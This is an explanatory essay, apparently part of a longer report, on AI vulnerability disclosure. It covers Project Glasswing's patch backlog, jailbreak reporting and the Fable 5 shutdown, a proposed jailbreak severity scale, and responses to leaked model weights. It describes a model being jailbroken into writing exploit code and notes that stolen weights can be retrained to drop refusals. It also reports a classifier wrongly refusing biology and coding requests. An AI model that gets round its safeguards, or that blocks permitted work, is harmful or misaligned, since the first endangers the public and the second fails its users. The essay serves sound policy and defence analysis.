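The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that many other companies would have models similar to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the advantage was smaller from the start, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic's patch tests are consistent with both views. Mythos Preview was far ahead at building exploits for Firefox (eight against two) but only modestly ahead at triggering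 the flaws (14 against 11). Neither figure measures how well a model finds unknown flaws. If attackers can find those with weaker models, restricting a model's release delays attackers mainly on flaws that are hard to exploit.

### Who is outside the circle?

At first, Glasswing's partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could not formally warn smaller banks that used the same software. In May, US congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks, and gave hospitals and utilities as examples.

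Anthropic had begun telling partners about revised terms in the days before the letter came out. The new terms, reported by Quartz (2026), let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies, open-source developers and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure standards. A spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. This was understandable, since a company doesn't want others to discuss flaws in its products before it has fixed them. But strict secrecy made less sense for flaws in shared software, because they put other organisations at risk as well as the partner that found them.

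The new terms allow partners to share information but don't require it. A small bank still depends on JPMorganChase choosing to tell it, and it needs staff who can act on the information. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need access to the best tools.

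By October, Anthropic had replaced this invited group with something closer to an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals with paid accounts, and Glasswing's members are moving into one of them. The sole maintainer of a small project can now apply, but someone who isn't looking for flaws has no reason to.

People without access to the model can still benefit from it. Everyone who uses Firefox, for example, got Mozilla's 271 repairs. But attackers can learn something about the old version from every repair, so an organisation that patches slowly may become less safe when its suppliers start fixing flaws faster. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May of a coming "patch wave". A clinic with one technician and 40 suppliers would have more patches to install, and an attacker needs only one that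 is not yet installed.

### Has patching kept up with finding?

Anthropic's figures for open-source software are the best data on what happens after a model finds a flaw. The company scans projects with Claude models, and outside security firms check some of the results before the software's maintainers receive a report. The Cloud Security Alliance reports the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) reports the November totals on a public dashboard.

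| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. The true number of new reports was higher, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

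The backlog may look worse than it is. Some maintainers ship fixes silently, so Anthropic may miss them. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and some of those may be false alarms. Claude also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview considered high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws but agreed with that rating for only 62.4%.

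But the reports cover only a fraction of what the models have found. The November dashboard lists 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Reviewers and maintainers can't keep up, and no one has yet told the maintainers about some of the confirmed flaws. VulnCheck points out that the longer this takes, the more likely it is that someone else has already found the flaw. Even once a patch exists, it may take weeks to reach users.

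Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has since answered part of that complaint by publishing a hash for each finding on its dashboard. A hash is a short code computed from the report that does not reveal its contents. When the report comes out, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that nobody altered the text. This proves what Anthropic knew, but not that a flaw is serious or that a patch is on its way.

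How quickly flaws are fixed seems to depend heavily on who repairs them. Mozilla's staff fixed 271 flaws in one release, and companies using an Anthropic tool to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they receive reports from many finders. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In August, Anthropic offered another $35 million in credits to groups that help maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to check that it doesn't break anything. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that sends unreviewed findings directly to projects that ask for them. This removes the wait for review but gives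 maintainers more to check.

### Less time to fix more flaws

In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time the company usually gives maintainers before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for all others, starting with flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Once a patch exists, the company will wait 30 days instead of 45 before it publishes full technical details. It says that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days, and that models can now help write fixes, so a fix shouldn't take that long.

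The first reason is strong, and PHP2Shell supports it. The second is weaker, at least for volunteers, who had patched about one reported flaw in eight by November. According to the May update, patching a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average. That is within 30 days, but the average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the company ways to avoid publishing thousands of unpatched flaws at once. It allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and more time for exceptionally complex repairs. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace before it sends many reports to one project. If it keeps that promise, the pace may protect users more than the disclosure deadline does, because a flaw has no deadline until Anthropic reports it. Until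 then, however, others can still find the flaw, and its maintainer can't begin to repair it.

Anthropic did not strictly apply its old 90-day limit, and some high and critical flaws had passed it unpublished by November. The company has now given the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and will begin publishing the overdue reports on 1 January. Anyone still running the unpatched software will then be exposed to attackers who read the reports.

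## How should a jailbreak be reported and fixed?

Ordinary users of a hosted AI model rarely need to know how a jailbreak works, because the provider can fix the model for everyone at once without any action from them. The owner of a weak cryptocurrency wallet, by contrast, has to create a new seed phrase and move the coins.

The obvious first step is to report the jailbreak privately to the provider. Finding someone at the company who will act on the report, agreeing on how serious the jailbreak is, and blocking it without also blocking legitimate work are harder. In June 2026, a disagreement about how serious a jailbreak was ended with the US government forcing one of the world's most capable models offline.

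### What a provider can change

The quickest remedy is usually a filter. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a user asks and what the model answers, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. The company can train a new classifier without changing the main model. It can also retrain the main model to decline more requests, but this usually takes longer and may change the model's behavior on other requests. If neither works in time, the company can switch the model off.

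Companies disagree about whether reports of single jailbreaks help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the fullest case for changing the system in their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure. They report that Google has said a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

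Both sides have a point, because blocking a reported jailbreak is much easier than building a model that nobody can jailbreak, which may be impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. The proof means that a way around the safeguards always exists, but not that attackers can find it easily, so a filter that makes them work harder is still worth having. Google's argument also doesn't justify turning reports away, since people doing the long-term work need examples to learn from.

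It is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Most software patches either close a hole or fail to, but Cattell and colleagues point out that AI models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. A model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, so the company has to test its repair many times and can only estimate how often it works.

### Too narrow or too broad

A filter trained on one report may recognise the reported examples but miss close variants. Publishing the original jailbreak after such a repair gives attackers a good starting point for finding a variant that still works. This is a reason to keep the full text private even after the company announces a fix, although such secrecy would make little sense for most patched software.

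A broad filter catches more variants of a jailbreak but also blocks more honest users. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. It would block about 100 legitimate requests for every harmful one.

The problem is worst in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Writing an exploit falls into the second most dangerous category, although professional testers do it every day with their clients' permission. Anthropic intended to block exploit writing for all Fable 5 users until it could better tell which users were trustworthy.

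Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material. It calls this a safety margin. The company distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock many. Its dispute with the government was largely about whether a particular jailbreak was minor.

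### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners could use because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards meant to stop the public from using that skill. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US and UK governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

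Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*). At least five other companies called officials too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

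Accounts conflict about what happened the next day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)).

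At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

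Anthropic objected that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, many less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

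Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist quoted earlier on PHP2Shell, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the model had done what defenders need such models to do. Her experience gives her opinion weight, although Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

The government has published much less about its reasons. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a timely fix or pause would have prevented the order. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, denied that the decision was based on a phone call. He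 said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but he referred questions about that evaluation to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global (2026)).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter hard to follow. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted nearly all foreigners. It also didn't explain which military uses it feared. It is unclear, too, whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives the model.

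Officials may have had a more urgent reason. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* cites a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If that were true, it would justify acting within hours. But nobody has published any evidence for it, and it would not explain why the attackers needed Fable 5 for something weaker models could do.

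Anthropic's objection is strong, but it doesn't fully address the government's concern. The tests compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what other models could produce. Officials could reasonably have worried about what else the same method might unlock, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed none of those abilities, but it published that conclusion after more than two weeks of joint review. The government had less evidence on 12 June, which was a reason for precaution, though not necessarily for a worldwide shutdown.

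### The repair and the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which suggests the repair had changed the government's assessment.

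Anthropic responded with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It adds that in a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. That last claim matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing something useful, about 70 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic monitors Fable 5 for misuse, so an attacker might lose their account first. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants.

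Anthropic admitted that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, users complained about tighter limits on coding and refusals of basic biology questions. The new classifier was for cybersecurity, so the biology refusals illustrate that users can't easily tell which safeguard has stopped them.

When the filter blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could also identify the same software flaws, so the fix may have done little to limit what an attacker could get from Anthropic. The fix would be more valuable if someone could have developed Amazon's method into a way to reach abilities that only Fable 5 had.

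Government testers examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the government issued the order. According to Anthropic, the testers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### When is withdrawal worth the cost?

Unlike every other remedy, withdrawing a model works before anyone understands the flaw. It stops all jailbreaks of that model, including any that nobody has found yet. It also makes a public warning much safer. When word got out that PHP had a severe flaw, people immediately started looking for it. The news about Fable 5 gave attackers a similar hint, but they could not test their guesses on the model because it was offline. They could still have tried other companies' models, which stayed online.

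The order mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access for about two and a half weeks. The order also covered Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix their own flaws therefore lost access for two weeks or more, while attackers could still use any other model.

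A shutdown makes the most sense when a jailbreak unlocks help that people can't get elsewhere, a single success could be catastrophic, and no adequate filter is ready. The chemical weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI seems to fit these conditions better than the milder one Amazon found, yet he got only an automated reply, while Amazon's finding led to a worldwide shutdown.

Providers can also choose a measure between a narrow filter and a shutdown, such as temporarily switching off the whole area of work in which the jailbreak occurred. Anthropic could, for example, have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 for two weeks while it investigated. Security staff would have lost a good tool, but the change wouldn't have affected users such as novelists and accountants. It isn't known whether either side proposed this, or whether the government would have accepted it.

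The episode may also discourage openness. If a report of a narrow jailbreak can take a company's best product off the market, the company has more reason to stop researchers from talking to governments. A predictable rule about which jailbreaks justify a shutdown would reduce that incentive.

### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four axes.

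| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up even experts at a dangerous task | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same |
| Breadth | Works for many targets or kinds of attack | Works for a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works at once, with little skill | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

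A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum severity level. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if a fix isn't likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but may not lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

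Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool built into a lot of software. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model could, the gain would have been high because the attacker would have had a new way into computers all over the world. If the same jailbreak led a model to Log4Shell today, the gain would be zero because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

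Publishing a jailbreak, by contrast, raises its severity score, because it scores nothing for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and gets the full score once it is public. A company can therefore justify asking for secrecy while the capability gain is high, but the justification weakens as other tools catch up and the gain falls. The scale gives a reason to reconsider secrecy from time to time, though it doesn't set an end date. The method may need to stay private for longer if it also works on newer and more capable models.

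Under this scale, Anthropic's test results would probably put Amazon's jailbreak at or near CJS-0. The first axis turns Anthropic's main objection to the shutdown into a rule, which is convenient for Anthropic. The rule is still sensible if the alternatives are open to everyone. But a rival model should count as an alternative only if it gives the same help without a jailbreak. Otherwise, a universal jailbreak that worked on every leading model could score zero at each company, because attackers could go to the others.

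Resilient Cyber raises a different problem, drawing on two decades of experience with CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used those ratings to decide what to patch first, although a rating doesn't show whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether the affected machine matters. The draft scale also leaves out most of that context, because it measures the jailbreak itself. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the same method worked on both.

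Resilient Cyber also doubts that AI companies should own a scale that rates their own products' failures. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The article's writer is a founding member of that project, but the concern about ownership doesn't depend on which body takes over.

### Where can a finder send a report?

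Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons in its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but cannot describe the jailbreak that produced it. Google doesn't confirm receiving unsafe-answer reports and doesn't promise to act on legal complaints.

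The best time to find a jailbreak is before release, when no one is exposed yet. In 2024 Anthropic, which already had an invite-only bounty programme for its released models, offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet deployed. It ran a similar test the following year (Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). But a pre-release test doesn't help someone who finds a jailbreak in a released model.

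Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. Its public bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company gives an email address for them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Under the policy that this programme replaced in May 2026, Anthropic promised a reply within three business days, supported researchers' right to publish once they had agreed on the timing, and let them report the same flaw to other companies (Anthropic (2026)). However, that policy excluded problems with model responses, so someone who emailed a jailbreak could not be sure that the promises applied.

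### Secrecy without an end date

Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks requires secrecy from researchers. Its agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". An embargo on a software flaw normally ends after a few months, but neither company's agreement has a time limit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy prevents harm while a jailbreak still works, but argue that after the company fixes it, secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation.

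The agreements are most harmful when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. It's unclear whether a researcher who has signed one company's agreement may warn the others, so a rule meant to keep a method from criminals may also keep it from companies that could block it. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this by expressly allowing researchers to tell other affected companies, but it doesn't pay researchers or cover chemical or biological weapons.

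Some researchers respond by refusing to take part. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that a participant would have to stay silent even if the company rejected the report. Others post their jailbreaks on social media, so the company has to try to fix the flaw before readers exploit it. A handful of forum comments can't show how common either response is, but publicity is an understandable choice for a researcher who expects no payment, credit or reply.

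Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep the harmful answers and the full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed. They could also alert governments and other affected companies. These terms fit the risks well because the public can learn that a safeguard failed, and how long the repair took, without learning how to reproduce the jailbreak.

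### Who decides whether a report is serious?

AI companies also decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often using unpublished criteria. They have a reason to rate it low, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Even FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads and that tests models for several developers, finds that companies dispute its severity ratings and set their own schedules for repairs. The Fable 5 dispute was much the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, officials considered it dangerous, and no independent body was responsible for deciding.

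Grading is difficult even for an honest company. People expect an AI model to make mistakes, so one bad answer proves little. Cattell and colleagues compare this with a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is hardly useful but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is very useful. A company can also dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed that companies publish what each model should and should not do, and that an independent panel use that description to settle disputes.

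Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise want companies to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an outside expert. If the company's leaders overruled the expert, the decision would appear in published totals. A company could still reject a finding, but people would notice if it did so often.

### One report for every affected company

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. A limited embargo would give the companies time to make repairs. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that the companies contribute to, and release figures on how long each repair took.

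Other researchers have been working towards something similar. Participants in a 2024 workshop called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Shayne Longpre and others developed those ideas in a 2025 paper. Some of the same people then built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026.

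FLARE-AI is meant to reduce the work of reporting a flaw to many organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations may need a day or more to fill in their separate forms. One form has 53 fields and another has seven, and Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports. FLARE-AI requires six answers, asks further questions only where they are relevant, and produces a single machine-readable report. It then suggests recipients, and the finder makes the final choice.

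Reports can go to CERT/CC, whose staff can review them and arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE number, which helps companies that have built products on the flawed model recognise that a warning applies to them. At its launch, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and it can't make a company reply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already has an agreement for sharing such information. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much members use it.

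A clearinghouse would create a new risk, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be very attractive to thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. But a clearinghouse that tested jailbreaks and managed embargoes would have to store at least some of the jailbreaks, and each company it told could also leak them. Its embargoes could be much shorter than the ten weeks that PHP's developers needed, since providers of hosted models don't have to wait for anyone to install a fix. Embargoes would be harder to end for models that people have already downloaded.

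## What can be done once model weights have leaked?

A provider can repair a model it hosts or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can do neither to a copy running on someone else's computers. Weak wallet keys could not be patched either, but their owners could move the coins, while a company whose weights have leaked has no comparable remedy.

### What a thief gains

Someone who runs a stolen model privately avoids the provider's filters on requests and answers, the logs that might reveal misuse, and the threat of losing an account. The provider cannot update the copy, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to release models safely. Closed models are also more capable on average than the open ones thieves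 could download for free.

Other ways of misusing a closed model leave the provider with more control than a weight leak does. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, according to Euronews (2026). As far as is publicly known, they could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out by closing that route. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accuse six China-based companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. But distillation takes a great many questions, all of which pass through the provider, and it produces only an imitation of the original model.

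### Has anyone stolen a model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It evidently does not count the well-known leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, where the files apparently came from people who had permission to use them.

The closest case to a confirmed theft since then is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 the company noticed that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and it began telling customers the next day. At first it had detected no access to their models or datasets, but on 9 November it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026)). A Taiwanese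 report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

An unfinished model belonging to a customer is probably worth much less than a leading laboratory's best one. By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a finished model. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a company may not notice one and has reasons to keep quiet if it does. Outsiders can get into such companies' systems. In September, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

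### What would an announcement change?

The effect of announcing a theft depends on who already has the weights. If only the thief has them, other criminals and governments learn from the announcement that there is a copy to buy or steal. The thief also learns that the company has noticed, and might sell the weights sooner as a result. In the simple race described earlier, the news raises h, the rate at which attackers do harm, but it can't speed up a remedy because none exists. Only likely victims who have some way to prepare can use the warning.

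If the weights are circulating in a small group, an announcement may do even more harm, because outsiders have more people to approach for a copy and many would try. For example, the group that got into Mythos Preview belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, according to the Bloomberg report cited by Euronews.

Once the weights are on a public site, attackers already know about them, while potential victims are less likely to read the forums where such files appear. The company should confirm the leak quickly and say what the model can do, but it has no reason to link to the files.

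A company may not know which of these situations it is in. Fireworks needed about a month to establish that the intruders had reached any models, and a private sale leaves no trace the victim can see. It seems safest to tell a few people privately at first, watch public sites for copies, and have a public statement ready in case a copy appears.

### How LLaMA and Mistral's model spread

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan a week later. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

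Meta did not deny the leak, and it began sending takedown requests. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People could only guess at its origin for a few days, until Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model (VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). The leaked version was compressed to run on cheaper hardware and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model.

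Mensch doesn't seem to have asked for a takedown. He commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its story. His public confirmation that the files were genuine could hardly have attracted many new attackers, because people had already noticed how good the model was. In early tests it mostly equalled or beat the best model Mistral had released openly, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

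### What takedowns can do

On 20 March 2023, about two and a half weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to take down a project that it said infringed copyright. Meta claimed that most of the project's forks (copies made by other users) infringed too, and GitHub applied the takedown request to the whole network of 403 repositories.

That was a large result for one letter, but it didn't contain the leak. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley still referred to LLaMA's "unrestrained availability" in a letter to Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). Takedowns reach websites that obey the law, and researchers and hobbyists are the people most likely to rely on those sites. A criminal can use BitTorrent or ask a friend. Speed matters more than the number of pages removed, because anyone who downloaded the file in the first hour can post it again.

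The legal basis for a takedown is also uncertain. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says that US copyright law generally does not protect facts and data, and a model's weights are a long list of numbers that a computer produced. If a user contests a removal, GitHub will restore the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

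A takedown request can also draw attention to a leak. GitHub publishes the complaints it acts on, with personal details removed, and Meta's complaint includes the project's address. This did Meta little harm because the leak was already well known. But if a file has been downloaded only a few times and has an uninformative name, a published complaint confirms that it is genuine. A private call to the hosting site might be better, if the site is willing to act on it.

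Altered copies are even harder to remove. When Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in 2026, GitHub at first processed a takedown of about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic later narrowed it to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. A programmer had used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, and that version stayed online (The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*). Nobody can rewrite weights in quite that way, but a thief can compress them or train them further until the files look nothing like the originals.

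Researchers are working on ways to recognise copies of leaked models. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) proposes a test for image generators in which the owner chooses a set of training examples, such as 5,000 out of 50,000, and keeps secret which ones are in it. A thief has practically no chance of guessing the set, but a verifier can use it to judge whether a suspect model derives from the stolen one, even after further training or compression. This could help an owner win a dispute over a copy that has turned up, but it can't find copies that are kept private.

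### What else is left to do

The first step is to close the breach, although this doesn't recover the leaked weights. According to 林, Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges, isolated affected systems and tightened monitoring. Such steps protect the next model and anything the intruder had not yet copied, but they don't always come in time or go far enough. On 24 October, less than three weeks after Fireworks discovered the first breach, an intruder reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider.

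Customers can also limit further losses once they know about a breach. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the software company Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. Notion says it first heard of the incident on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that intruders might have accessed customer data. An earlier private notice would have carried little risk, since it would not have given attackers any information.

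Developers should also tell governments about a leak early, even if the law doesn't require it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Police and intelligence services can look for the thief, seize servers and watch for attempts to sell the weights, which a company can't do alone. They may achieve little against a foreign state that keeps the copy to itself.

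Other AI laboratories can check whether the same intruder got into their systems, especially if they share a supplier with the victim. To do this, they need to know how the break-in happened, but rarely which model the thief took. A report to them that leaves out the model does less damage if it leaks.

The most useful long-term measure is probably to strengthen whatever the thief is likely to attack. The company has one advantage here, because it still has the model and can test what the model is good at. If the model is very good at finding software flaws, the company can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws it finds, as the participants in Project Glasswing did. If it gives dangerous help with biology, firms that make DNA to order can screen their orders more strictly.

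This preparation takes time, as the slow repair of PHP showed, while the thief could start using the model as soon as the files were copied. Some targets also have no obvious defence, such as people who might believe a convincing forged letter from a relative. When harm is this widespread, only a public warning reaches the victims, even if it also interests attackers.

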